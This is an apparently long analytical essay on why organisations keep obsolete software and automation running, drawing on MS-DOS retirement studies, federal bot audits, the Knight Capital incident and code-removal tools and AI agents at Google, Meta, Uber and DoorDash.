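Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019), in *Intensifying to cease*, traced how four software companies gave up the office products they had built for MS-DOS, the text-based operating system that Windows replaced in the 1990s. The researchers held 49 interviews in 2008 and 2009, mostly with managers and engineers, and read contracts, support manuals and letters to clients. The companies sold to the same national market and faced the same change in technology, so differences between them are easier to trace to the systems they were leaving.

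The researchers began with five mechanisms that keep a system in use. They call them self-reinforcing because each round strengthens the next.

- Indwelling: the more people work with a system, the less attention they pay to its details.
- Legitimisation: the more people accept it as the proper system, the more readily others accept it too.
- Learning: the more people know about it, the better they use it.
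- Resource complementarity: the more staff, money and data a company fits around it, the more value the company gets from it.
- Routinisation: the more widely people use it, the easier it is to coordinate work through it, and the more they keep to the same way of working.

Some of these would have helped the invoice script survive, since colleagues worked from its list every Monday and credit control had built a spreadsheet on it. None of the five requires one person to shift a burden onto another, so they could all keep a sole trader's script running. Because learning, complementarity and routine make a system more useful, they also explain why people keep systems that are still worth having.

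In three of the four companies, managers had to strengthen some of these mechanisms for a while before they could retire the system, although earlier research had suggested that a company ends a system by weakening them. Mehrizi and colleagues divide the process into four phases, though the companies often went back and forth between them. In "realisation", staff look critically at the old system while still relying on it. In "reversion", they develop it further, because clients still need it and the new system isn't ready. In "handover", they build connections that carry data and functions across. In "marginalisation", the company stops training people on the old system, ends support contracts and removes the tools for working on it.

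A company that drops an old system too early can't serve its clients, so reversion isn't necessarily a failure of nerve. At MedCo, a pseudonymous firm of about 100 people, staff had spent weeks discussing the limitations of MS-DOS among themselves when a senior engineer began criticising it in front of a customer during a sales demonstration. The marketing manager stopped the engineer by treading on their toes under the table. MedCo's managers spent three years defending and improving products they had already decided to replace. When clients bought laser printers that MS-DOS had no built-in way to control, the engineers had to learn more about MS-DOS than they had ever known.

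Handover also requires people to learn more about the old system, because they can't move data out of it without understanding how it stores them. Whoever removes unowned automation usually starts with no understanding of it. They have to study the script to get rid of it, and most of that knowledge becomes worthless afterward. In the model, these hours are part of the removal cost, R. The remover may lose more time than that, since whoever becomes the expert on an obsolete system is likely to get every later question about it. The head of support at LargLenient, one of the two large companies, never sent junior engineers to fix MS-DOS products because "they may go there and never come back!" The company paid for senior designers to do it instead.

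| Company | Staff in 2009 | Commitments to clients | Dependence between products | Time to end the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCo | 40 | Limited | Limited | 3 years |
| MedCo | 100 | Moderate to extensive | Limited | 8 years |
| LargStrict | 900 | Extensive, but avoidable | Extensive | 11 years |
| LargLenient | 450 | Extensive and unavoidable | Extensive | More than 13 years |

SmallCo had one MS-DOS product and about ten clients. In 1993 its chief executive and engineers saw no reason to invest further in MS-DOS, but the financial officer, who was also a main shareholder, resisted for more than a year because the product worked and clients were still asking for it. They split the business in 1994 to settle the argument. The chief executive kept the brand and built a Windows product from scratch. The financial officer took the licence and the maintenance contracts to a new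 company, along with a senior developer and two support staff, and SmallCo sent most support requests there. This gave the person who still valued the old product both its income and its upkeep. Few companies would split over an old product, but a department that insists on keeping an old script could take on all of its upkeep in much the same way.

LargLenient couldn't separate its old products from its new ones so easily. About 700 clients used its 18 products, which shared data and functions, and the company accepted almost every request, including requests to add Windows features to the MS-DOS versions. It needed one team to support the old products, another to design the new ones and a third to build "gateways" that carried data between them. Engineers sometimes had to postpone a faster database design until the gateway team found a way to move the old data into it. The gateways also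 made it easier for clients to keep using the old products, so LargLenient built them to carry data mainly in one direction and set dates for removing them. Its formal duty to support MS-DOS ended in 2005, but it still made occasional repairs after that.

LargStrict's new products arrived three years later than planned, and clients who were waiting for them asked for changes to the old ones. Because the new products had to support the old data and functions, every change to the old system meant more work on its replacement. That could delay the launch further, giving clients time to ask for more changes. LargStrict interrupted this cycle by resisting major changes for the last two years before the launch, and then set its clients a strict deadline for switching. It also encouraged its MS-DOS specialists to start their own firms, more than 15 in all, and passed support requests to them. This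 gave the specialists, who had the most to lose from the change, a reason to go along with it.

LargStrict finished at least two years sooner than LargLenient, although it had twice as many staff. The deadline may have helped, but LargStrict also had more bargaining power over its clients, so the comparison can't show how much the deadline mattered.

Much of the delay at these companies fits the rival explanations better than the incentive one. Clients were paying for MS-DOS support, so the old products were still worth having, and the links between products made removal slow and risky. Only SmallCo's dispute clearly set one person's interest against the rest of the company's. All four companies eventually finished, so the study can't show what separates companies that finish from those that give up. The interviewees were also describing events up to 15 years old, and may have remembered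 a more orderly process than the one they went through.

The four companies show that a system can last for a decade even when managers understand it and have the authority to stop it. Government has many examples. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, identified the ten critical federal systems that most needed modernising. The oldest was about 50 years old, and each had a responsible agency and a budget. Mehrizi and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of federal agencies in which maintaining old systems took 70% of a $62 billion annual technology budget.

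These systems are evidence against the idea that software persists mainly because nobody owns it. They are weaker evidence against the incentive explanation, because owners can have poor incentives too. An official who expects to stay for three years would have to manage the disruption of replacing a system, while a successor would get the savings. But many of these systems also do essential work, so even an official who expected to stay for 20 years might put off replacing them.

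### Two systems at once, and skills that fade

Some companies install a new system but never manage to retire the old one. *Stuck in the Middle* (Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila, 2025) studies an organisation where this happened with business-intelligence software, which turns company data into reports. Both systems were commercial products. The researchers link bought software to a lack of control over external systems, among other conditions.

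The incentive model assumes that a department willing to pay for removal can go ahead, but a department that depends on systems outside its control may have to wait for somebody else to change them. Giving that department the whole saving wouldn't help much. Meanwhile, the organisation has to maintain two systems, and whoever does the removal will have to understand each new link between them.

Removing automation can expose a loss of skill that nobody had noticed while the software was running. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm whose managers discontinued software that handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as equipment that a company keeps for years. The software had seemed to work well, but once it was gone, it became clear that the accountants had lost some of the skill it replaced.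 This disrupted their daily work and the firm's processes, and both the staff and the company had to find ways of coping.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this loss of skill builds up. As people rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the automation is doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the results, and their skills erode. Less skilled staff would presumably rely on the automation even more. Workers and managers may not notice, because the work still gets done.

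This process can make a system no longer worth retiring. In the earlier example, retiring a script saved $40,000 over five years and cost $17,000, counting $12,000 in work and a 5% chance of a $100,000 loss. Suppose the company delays until the staff have forgotten how to do the task by hand, and the chance of that loss rises to 30%. Retirement now costs $42,000, more than it saves. A manager who then leaves the script alone is making the right decision for the company, even if the company should have retired it years earlier.

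Maintaining an automation includes making sure people can still do the task by hand, but its builder is unlikely to do this. The analyst who wrote the invoice script had no reason to make colleagues match a few payments by hand each month for practice.

Skill loss matters only if people have to take the work back. When the accounting package took over matching payments, nobody at that company needed the old skill, so its loss can't explain why the invoice script kept running. Skill loss better explains why organisations keep automation they still use but no longer understand. The 2018 study covers one firm, which the researchers chose because it could reveal the effect. It shows that an organisation can lose a skill without noticing, but a company chosen at random might have kept its skills or recovered them within days. The accountants had also once known how to do the work, unlike the programmers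 who learned less about a new library when an AI assistant helped them.

### Bots on the books at three federal agencies

Auditors have examined several US government bot programmes that began in about 2018, when the White House was urging agencies to move staff from "low-value" to "high-value" work. Agencies had a reason to report large savings. In three cases, auditors compared the savings agencies claimed with the evidence.

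| Agency | Hours a year that it claimed or expected to save | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | More than 240,000 | Nobody had checked the hours with the bots' users |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | 13,644, from 14 bots | About 1,015, from seven bots |
| Internal Revenue Service | 11,250, from one bot | About 2,740 in its first year |

The housing department's results were the furthest from its claims, according to its inspector general's report, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023). The chief information officer's staff had listed 14 bots as working. The offices meant to use them had abandoned two without ever using them. Three more were finished but unused, and two were parts of another bot already counted.

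One bot accounted for 9,100 of the claimed hours, or two-thirds of the total. It was meant to summarise reports for a financial audit, but it took about three years to build, and by then staff had done the work by hand. Another bot cost at least $489,885 in contractors' fees and was meant to save 100 hours a year by emailing people who were late with their security training. Even if the department had used it for five years, each hour saved would have cost about $980. HUD OIG pointed out that ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could probably have done the job.

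The savings figures were estimates the offices made before the bots were built. The chief information officer's staff ran the programme, and the offices took part mainly as clients, proposing tasks and helping with tests. If a bot cost an office nothing, the office had little reason to estimate its savings cautiously or to tell anybody when it stopped using it. Nobody could compare the estimated savings with the costs, because the department didn't track the cost of each bot or of the whole programme.

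The people keeping the list didn't know that the offices had dropped the two abandoned bots still on it, though they had ways to find out. The department's policy called for an annual assessment of each bot, ending in a decision to rework or retire it, but nobody carried these out. The software could also keep a central log of what every bot did, but it wasn't storing one, and neither the officials nor the contractor who administered the software had noticed.

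The missing log may have been an oversight, but ignorance is a less likely explanation for the missing assessments, because the policy was the department's own. Only two federal employees managed the programme, both alongside other work, and officials called staffing their greatest problem. This resembles the capability trap as much as a misplaced incentive.

The department was also losing the people who understood its working bots. The programme began in the chief financial officer's department in 2018, moved to the chief information officer in December 2020, and passed to another office there in April 2022, when its manager's post fell vacant. The department had depended on contractors to build and run the bots, and it stopped funding their main contract in March 2022. Its own staff had little training and couldn't properly maintain the bots if they stopped working or needed changes. Somebody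 was always responsible for the programme, at least on paper, but by the spring of 2022 the office in charge no longer had enough people who could repair the bots.

At the Internal Revenue Service, too few people used a bot that gathered information from several websites to help staff decide whether a vendor was fit to receive a government contract. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, estimates that the bot saved 2.5 hours on each of 1,096 contracts in its first year. Staff may have done the same checks by hand for another 1,618. Managers hadn't required staff to use the bot because they wanted "a grass roots acceptance" and worried about morale.

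Even if everyone had used it, the bot would probably have fallen short of the expected 11,250 hours a year. Reaching that total would take 4,500 checks a year at 2.5 hours each, but the agency signed only 2,774 new contracts in the 13 months the auditors examined.

The bot's contractor cost $376,450, which came out of the technology department's general budget and didn't appear in the automation programme's accounts. The procurement office got the saved hours. TIGTA valued the first year's saving at $328,800, which would have covered the contractor's cost in about 14 months, so the bot was probably worth building. The missing cost record matters more later, when somebody has to decide whether to keep the bot. The agency agreed to give each automation project its own code for recording costs.

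None of the three agencies had a full record of what each bot cost. This supports one premise of the incentive explanation, that the people who benefit from an automation often don't see its costs, but it doesn't show that hidden costs kept any particular bot running. Auditors tend to look where they expect trouble, so their reports may leave out well-run programmes.

The General Services Administration has made the most progress on measuring its bots. In June 2026, after limited testing, the GSA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had taken appropriate steps to measure the hours its bots save and track what each one costs to develop. Development costs help an agency decide whether to build another bot, but deciding whether to retire one requires knowing what it still saves and what it costs to keep running. If GSA records only what the auditors asked for, it won't know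 what its bots cost to keep running.

### What happened to the bots that GSA retired

The General Services Administration does retire bots. By December 2022, its programme was less than five years old and had decommissioned 24 bots, about one in six of the total, with 119 still active. It is unclear whether 24 was too few, because the agency hadn't yet verified which of the active bots were saving any time.

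When the agency decommissioned a bot, it also had to withdraw access from the bot's custodians, the employees who ran it. They had access to both the bot and the data it used. The agency was late in doing this for 55 of the 56 custodians of decommissioned bots. Seven of them had been assigned to a bot that handled social security numbers, and they kept their access for almost ten months after it was decommissioned. Eight custodians still had access to a decommissioned bot when the auditors arrived. According to the programme director, the agency hadn't withdrawn access from any of the 13 developers either.

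When the auditors named the eight custodians, managers promptly removed their access, so the work probably wasn't difficult and probably nobody had a reason to keep the access. Either nobody had noticed the access, or nobody was responsible for removing it. A list would fix the first problem, but the second would return as soon as the auditors left. In June 2023 the programme set up a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days, but it did not include the developers.

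The agency's policy had also required a comprehensive review of every bot each year to approve it for continued use. This might have prevented unneeded bots from lingering, since a bot would stay only if somebody decided to keep it. The programme never completed the reviews, and it never developed the required monitoring, which was supposed to raise an alert when a bot read or moved more data than it should. In February 2023, four months after the audit began, the agency deleted both requirements from the policy, along with the weekly log checks.

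Programme staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. They may have been right, because reviewing 119 bots a year means finishing more than two a week, and requirements that everyone ignores don't protect anyone. But when staff skipped the work, they put at risk not only themselves but also the people who ran the connected systems and those whose data the systems held.

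Responsibility for the connected systems was divided as well. Each system had a security plan, which was supposed to list the bots that used it. The auditors read 16 of these plans. None described the bots' access as the policy required, and seven didn't mention bots at all. The bot programme's managers knew which bots used which systems, but said that ensuring the plans were up to date was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority. The staff who ran the systems were responsible for the plans but didn't necessarily know about the bots. Anyone who relied on one of these plans when retiring a system could easily break a bot that the plan didn't list.

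The agency accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It objected to a warning that a bot could wrongly delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, saying its controls made this technically impossible. The auditors answered that the passage was background about bots in general, drawn from a guide by a federal group that the agency had founded. The agency also maintained that its policy changes kept the bots secure, but it promised to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots, which it had reduced to a suggestion during the audit.

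The agency's strongest objection was to the figure of 55 out of 56. The auditors counted access as late if the agency hadn't removed it within 14 days. The agency pointed out that its policy only required someone to notify the account managers within 14 days, and the GSA Office of Inspector General describes the rule the same way elsewhere in its report. The figure is therefore based on a stricter deadline than the policy set. The objection doesn't excuse delays of four or ten months, or the developers who never lost their access.

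Four of the seven recommendations were still open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), and the agency had moved their deadline from July 2025 to August 2026. The open ones involve reassessing the agency's whole bot policy, enforcing it, and reviewing the security plans of every system that bots already use. The three no longer open involved removing access to decommissioned bots and adding steps to the process for approving bots. With only seven recommendations this could be chance, but the agency seems to have found it easier to write procedures for future bots than to check existing ones.

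### Unused code at Knight Capital

None of these audits describes a disaster, but leftover code can cause one. The best-known case is Knight Capital, a US trading firm that was the subject of a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which had sent out customers' share orders in small pieces. It left the code on its servers, where other software could still start it. Two years later, Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

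In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server started Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. Knight made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

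Knight's experience shows that dead code can be expensive to keep, even if it needs little upkeep. Power Peg had needed almost no attention for nine years, then caused all its losses in one morning. But the accident happened while Knight was replacing the code, so it shows the danger of removal as well as delay. Removing Power Peg carefully in 2003, when people still remembered how it worked, would probably have been safer than replacing it hurriedly in 2012.

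The case is weaker evidence about incentives. Knight bore the trading loss itself, so the firm as a whole had good reason to delete the code. The engineers in 2003 may have had no such reason, or they may have thought that removing harmless code wasn't worth a day's work, and for most dead code they would have been right. If a piece of unused code has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a loss as large as Knight's, keeping it costs an average of $4,600 a year, which would justify a few days of careful removal. If the chance is one in ten million, the cost is $46. An engineer can't estimate from one accident which figure is closer.

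## What happens when removal is paid for, automated or made the default

Google, Meta and Uber have each built teams or tools to delete code that other people wrote and no longer use. These programmes come closest to testing the incentive explanation, because they change who does the removal work or what happens if nobody does it. In the earlier worked example, a central team that kept the whole saving and bore any loss would spend $17,000 to save $40,000, so it would retire the script that 20 departments had left running. If the incentive explanation is right, such a team should find plenty to remove.

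### A team whose job is removal

In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Wright argues that when Google replaces a shared piece of software, the infrastructure team that wants the old version gone should do the work of moving other teams off it. Wright calls telling every team to make the switch itself an "unfunded mandate". Each team gets too little of the benefit to bother, and the company pays for the move either way. Wright therefore describes funding the infrastructure team as "just internalizing the externalities that an unfunded mandate creates". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding, like the errors that the analyst's invoice script left for colleagues to correct.

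Wright's other main argument is that a central team learns how to make a change once, while 20 separate teams would each have to learn it. A company might therefore want a central team even if every department were happy to do its own removals, so the success of such a team doesn't prove that incentives were the problem.

When Google only labels a system obsolete, engineers start slightly fewer new uses of it but rarely give up the existing ones. When it sets a deadline but provides no staff to help, the affected teams resent the extra work, which usually delays the removal. Google therefore recommends setting a deadline and assigning a specialised team that stays until the old system is gone. That team needs the power to break other teams' software if those teams ignore enough warnings.

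This is roughly what the incentive explanation predicts, since a label gives people information but leaves them with the work. Google has also found that teams move without being pushed when the new system is dramatically better for them, which fits the explanation if the benefit to them outweighs the work of moving. But the chapter reports engineers' experience rather than counts of removals. A specialised team also brings expertise and a deadline as well as a budget, so its results may not be due to funding alone.

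Even a funded team can struggle to get credit for removing a system. If the team has done its job well, nobody is using the old system by the time it is switched off, so few people outside the team notice. Google advises recognising smaller steps along the way, such as deleting a major component, as it would when building a product.

A central team can also create work for everyone else. Wright says that as Google's tools improved, a single engineer could easily burden many reviewers across the company. Google now asks anyone planning a very large change to get approval from a committee, which occasionally replies that a cleanup isn't worth doing. Owners of the affected code can object, but they have no veto. They often give these changes only a cursory look because they trust the central team too much, so Google sends most of the changes to one expert instead.

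Suppose a central team would spend $12,000 to remove a script and be credited with the $14,000 that keeping it would waste. Other departments would bear the $5,000 expected loss from the removal. The team would remove the script for a gain of $2,000, but the company could expect to be $3,000 worse off. A removal team therefore needs to be held responsible for any losses it causes, as well as credited with the savings.

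### Finding what nobody runs

Much of the work of removing automation is finding out whether anybody still needs it. Google's Sensenmann does this automatically for code, as Norman, a Google engineer, describes.

Google's build system records which pieces of code each program depends on, so Sensenmann can find libraries (collections of shared code) that no program includes. To find unused programs, it checks the log entry that each internal program writes when it runs. If one program ran yesterday and another last ran more than a year ago, Sensenmann marks the first as alive, along with everything it depends on, and proposes deleting the second and any library that only the second used.

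Tests make unused code harder to identify. Google's testing system runs a library's tests whether or not any real program uses the library. If Sensenmann counted those runs as use, it could never delete tested code, so it keeps or deletes a library and its test together. When it's unclear which library a test belongs to, Sensenmann picks the one with the most similar name.

Sensenmann sends each proposed deletion to engineers for review. By 2023 it was submitting more than 1,000 a week and had deleted nearly 5% of all Google's C++ code. Many engineers were grateful, but others resisted, and Norman says feedback was more often negative than positive. Some needed reassurance that they could restore deleted code from the version history. Engineers at Google have also objected to the removal of old systems by saying "I like this code!" An engineer who keeps code out of affection bears little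 of the burden, which falls mainly on the people who run the tests and update code across the whole company.

Google estimates that automatic deletion has saved maintenance worth tens of times what it cost. Norman doesn't show the calculation, but if the estimate is roughly right, Google had been keeping a lot of code that wasn't worth maintaining. That counts against the idea that old software usually survives because it is useful. The code may still have survived because nobody knew it was unused, since nobody could easily have listed such code before Sensenmann.

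Meta's equivalent is the Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework, or SCARF, which removes both code and stored data. It first uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to map which parts refer to which, and then adds logs of actual use. For example, if a program lists web addresses with the code that handles each one, static analysis would find a reference to the code for the photos page, but only the logs can show that nobody visits that page. SCARF can also delete groups of code that refer to one another but that nothing else uses.

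Meta says SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years, in more than 370,000 changes. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives a similar total, 104 million lines, but seems to attribute it to a single year. The five-year period is probably right, since Meta gives it twice. In one year SCARF also removed 12.8 million types of data, such as database tables, from 21 storage systems.

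SCARF originally examined each piece of code separately. When Meta switched to analysing the whole map at once, it removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of its largest codebases. This suggests that finding unused code was a real obstacle, even for a company that had already decided to pay for removal. The result is also consistent with the incentive explanation, because a team with the money and authority to delete code will delete more when it can find more, while departments that had to do the work themselves might have ignored the longer list.

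Some of SCARF's mistaken deletions have reached live products. Meta says it has other ways of catching them, but it doesn't say how many mistaken deletions there were or what harm they did, so readers can't tell whether SCARF deletes too much. In some programming languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to delete code without human review.

Like the activity logs of idle servers, Sensenmann and SCARF can't show whether anyone needs software that is still running. Meta stops automatic deletion at any sign of use. If part of a discontinued product still receives one request a day, an engineer has to decide whether to delete it. Sensenmann would have kept the redundant invoice script and every library it used. The two programmes therefore provide better evidence about dormant software than about software that runs without achieving anything.

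### Time and badges for cleaning up

Meta also encourages its engineers to clean up by hand. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams should spend 20% to 30% of their engineering effort on a programme called Better Engineering. Engineers earn badges for their profiles, including one for deleting 100,000 lines of code. None of the seven companies in Besker and colleagues' survey had such a reward scheme.

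About 14% of code changes at Meta were meant to improve existing code, compared with 4% in an earlier study elsewhere. Only 4.3% carried the Better Engineering label, so most of this work happened outside the official programme. Engineers may clean up code because they want to, or because the company makes cleanup respectable by setting aside time for it. The study can't separate these causes, and it doesn't compare engineers who could earn badges with those who couldn't.

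Mockus and colleagues also studied a six-month drive to remove dead code in one part of Meta. In the three months afterwards, the median time to write a change to the affected files was 41% lower than in the three months before. The files also accounted for fewer outages, but the size of that fall is unclear because the paper gives an odds ratio of 5.2, while the percentages in its table imply about 2.4. Removing dead code seems to have helped the people who worked on the files next. However, the study had no comparison group for these results, and teams may have chosen files that were temporarily causing more trouble than usual.

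### Writing the deletion for the author

Uber tried to make removal easier for the people already responsible for it. Its developers use feature flags, switches in the code that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. Once everyone has the feature, the switch and the code for the old version are no longer needed, but developers often leave them in place. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes a tool that helps remove them. Every week, Uber's system lists flags that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks. Piranha finds the code each flag has made unreachable, writes the deletion and sends it to the flag's author, who can accept, edit or reject it.

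Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha wrote deletions for 1,381 flags, or 17% of the total. Developers accepted 65% of the deletions without edits. They dealt with more than 88% overall, and 75% within a week.

That is a good response from people who gained little by replying. Piranha turned a tedious job into a short review, though it didn't give authors a bigger share of the saving. In the worked example, suppose a tool cuts the work of removal from $12,000 to $500 and the chance of a loss from 5% to 1%. Removal then costs $1,500, including the expected loss, so a department's own $2,000 share of the saving would be enough to justify it. A company can therefore get more removals by making them cheaper, even if the costs still fall on the wrong people.

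Uber had a tool that made flags easier to remove, but developers wouldn't reliably start it themselves, so Uber had to run it on a schedule. Some developers then left the finished deletions waiting, so Uber added a bot to remind them. Barik and colleagues also point out that a flag's author may have changed teams or left the company.

AI has extended this approach to code that simpler tools can't handle. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes how Google used its Gemini model to remove old experiment flags. Deleting the flags from the main code went well, but the tests were harder because one test may check several flags. Google left the hardest tests to human reviewers, who also found them difficult.

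Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a system that removes feature flags at the delivery company DoorDash. One AI agent finds where a flag appears and checks which setting customers receive, since the default in the code may be out of date. After an engineer confirms the setting, another agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the deletion for review. Of the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 31 as written and 14 after minor revisions. In the other five, the agent missed part of a long chain of code, and an engineer had to finish the removal. Chandratre and Datar found no bugs caused by any of the 50.

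Each removal cost an average of $4.79 in AI fees and took 13.8 minutes, compared with an estimated one to two hours for an engineer. At that price, DoorDash could clear all 1,659 of its stale flags for about $8,000, plus the time engineers spend checking. If unowned code persisted only because removing it took too much time and money, it should soon become rare at companies with tools like this.

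DoorDash's developers create about 2,300 new flags a month, which Chandratre and Datar say is why the backlog of stale flags is growing faster than teams can clear it. Their figures don't quite show this, because the stale flags amount to less than one month's new ones and only 3% of the 56,000 flags in the system. Teams may already be removing most of their old flags, or many old flags may fall outside DoorDash's definition of "stale".

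Meta now has more trouble reviewing code than writing it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent called RACER that removes dead code among other chores. Across all its tasks, about 3,000 of its changes go into Meta's code each week, 59% of them without human revision. Meta's developers are making 51% more changes each than a year earlier, and reviewers are handling a smaller share within a day. A deletion that an AI agent writes in minutes can therefore wait for review behind new features.

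Meta lets software approve low-risk changes, and it counts dead code removal among them. A type of automated change loses automatic approval if changes of that type have caused an incident in the past 60 days. This rule guards against a removal team ignoring what it breaks. Few of the approved changes cause trouble, but Meta picked them because they looked safe, so this doesn't show that automatic review is better than human review.

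Companies may also have to ask AI agents explicitly to delete things, because the agents may otherwise leave old code in place, as many people did with the Lego blocks. *RepoClean* (2026), a test of how well coding agents clear out obsolete code, cites research on "deletion avoidance" when AI models edit code.

None of these removal programmes had a control group, and most changed several things at once. Google gave the work to a dedicated project and also made unused code far easier to find. Meta did much the same. The rise in removals could therefore be due to funding, detection or both. To separate the two, a company could give every department the same list of unused automations and the same ready-made deletions, but provide a central team to only a random half of the departments. If the incentive explanation is right, the departments with a central team should retire many more automations.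 Uber's results suggest that the gap might be small where the deletions are easy to check.

### Changing what happens when nobody acts

If nobody replies to a deletion proposed by Piranha, the old flag stays. Meta's SCARF, by contrast, notifies the team responsible for unused data of the planned deletion and goes ahead unless somebody objects. This removes the advantage that inaction usually gives old software. The three rules below work the same way, though each has its own weaknesses.

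A trial switch-off shows who depends on something before anyone deletes it. Meta says its SCARF system first blocks all reading and writing of the data for a set period, so unknown users get an error while the data still exist. Google announces planned outages of an old system in the weeks and months before removing it, and makes each one longer than the last. Both methods make removal less risky, even if nobody understands the software.

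However, the trial has to last long enough. If a job runs on one day a year and the company doesn't know which, a 30-day switch-off has only an 8% chance of catching it. Emergency tools are even harder to catch, because nobody knows when the next emergency will be. Mockus and colleagues list this as a risk of removing dead code at Meta. Meta argues that some rarely used software should still be deleted, such as a feature for an event that happens every few years, because building a new version is usually better than maintaining the old one between events.

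Complaints can also carry too much weight in a trial. If credit control got all the remaining benefit of the script in the worked example, it would protest as soon as the script stopped, while the other 19 departments might not notice. The complaint would prove that somebody uses the script, but not that it is worth keeping. Google's removal teams can overrule such complaints, though Google admits that the teams may back down if the last remaining user is a system the whole company relies on.

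An expiry date goes further by switching an automation off unless someone renews it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, disables scheduled jobs in a public project after 60 days without activity in the project. It also removes customers' own job-running machines from its lists if they haven't connected for 14 days. GitHub (2022) shortened this limit from 30 days because customers found the lists hard to manage.

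GitHub disables scheduled jobs in inactive projects, whether or not the jobs are useful. A yearly job in a project that nobody otherwise touches would be disabled before its next run, while a useless job in a busy project could continue indefinitely. *PSA*, a notice to users of the Julia programming language, warned that the rule might have switched off CompatHelper, a job that proposes updates to software packages. Such a job may be most useful in a finished package that nobody is changing. The owner can turn a disabled job back on.

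People can also automate the renewal. A program called *gh-workflow-immortality* goes through a user's projects and re-enables their scheduled jobs, which resets the 60-day count. This is convenient for anyone with many quiet projects, but nobody then has to consider whether the jobs are still needed. If the person who set up the program leaves, it could become an unowned automation that keeps dozens of others running.

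Similar rules are now appearing for AI agents. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built a prototype register in which an agent's approval goes stale unless it has passed a recent test. The system automatically re-tests stale agents, renews those that pass and starts withdrawing those that fail. They tried it on six agents, backdating some records to check that the system detected stale agents, and only simulated a withdrawal. The tests measure how well an agent does its job, so an accurate agent could keep passing even if nobody needs its answers.

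Asking a person to renew each agent avoids that problem, but people may approve renewals without thinking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warns that users who face thousands of permission requests from agents will start approving them by reflex. A manager responsible for 200 agents that expire every quarter would have 800 renewal decisions a year, or about three every working day. Clicking "renew" takes a second and avoids any blame for breaking something, while checking whether an agent is needed could take an hour.

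Even after careful thought, credit control would renew its script, because the other departments pay most of the upkeep. An expiry date is good at removing automation that nobody wants, but if somebody wants it at other people's expense, the company would also have to charge whoever renews it for the upkeep.

When an owner leaves, automatic transfer passes the role to someone else. Google does this on a small scale when a large change needs approval. If one owner of the code doesn't respond, the system adds other reviewers. Microsoft requires every AI agent to have a sponsor, a role that a successor can take over. If the role goes to the departing sponsor's manager, the agent still has someone who can switch it off.

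The manager may know nothing about the agent, though. Suppose ten people on a team each sponsor 15 agents, and two of them leave each year. Their manager would inherit 30 agents a year, and the register would show a sponsor for every one even if the manager had never looked at them. A new sponsor also has little reason to retire an agent if the company gets the savings but the sponsor gets blamed for a mistake. The new sponsor is more likely to decide whether to keep an agent if it stops after, say, 30 days unless they state what it is for.

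On some platforms, a scheduled job fails when the employee whose account it runs under leaves. To prevent such outages, it is sensible for companies to run jobs under a machine account that doesn't belong to any employee. But then nobody's departure will prompt the company to ask whether it still needs the job.

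## Whether the same incentives would keep AI-maintained workflows running

Suppose the company in the invoice example had given an AI agent the job of keeping the analyst's script working. When the bank changes its file format, the agent finds that payments no longer match, rewrites the part that reads the file and tests it. Nobody has to correct a wrong match by hand, so nobody discovers that the script has no owner. After the new accounting package takes over the matching, the agent continues to maintain the script even though it is no longer needed.

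That script would be an AI-maintained workflow, meaning a recurring process in which AI does most of the repairs and changes to the code or instructions. Such workflows still seem to be uncommon, at least in open-source software. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* traced later changes to 854,139 lines written by agents and people. People made most of the changes to the agents' lines, whichever way the researchers counted. When an agent did change those lines, it was almost always the agent that had written them. Two earlier studies cited in the paper disagree about who maintains AI-written code. In one, people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI had created, while in the other, most follow-up fixes came from the agent that had made the original change. Because there is so little experience with fully AI-maintained workflows, both sides of the argument rely on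 evidence about related work, such as updating and deleting old code.

### What AI changes in the model

In the earlier model, a company gains from retiring an automation when (u − b')·T is greater than R + p·L. A single department bears the same cost but gets only 1/N of the saving. AI could change most of these terms, but researchers have measured only some of the effects.

| Term | Likely effect of AI | Basis |
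|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Lower | Measured on programming tasks |
| Builder's share of upkeep, s | Unchanged, unless the builder's department pays the AI bill | Inferred |
| Upkeep, u | Lower for repairs and documentation, unclear for risk | Partly measured |
| Remaining benefit, b' | Higher if AI adapts the automation to new needs | Inferred |
| Years it would otherwise run, T | Longer | Inferred |
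| Work of removal, R | Much lower for code | Measured at a few large companies |
| Chance of a loss, p | Unclear | Measured, with mixed results |
| Size of the loss, L | Larger if people forget how to do the work | Inferred from older automation |
| Departments sharing the saving, N | Unchanged | Inferred |

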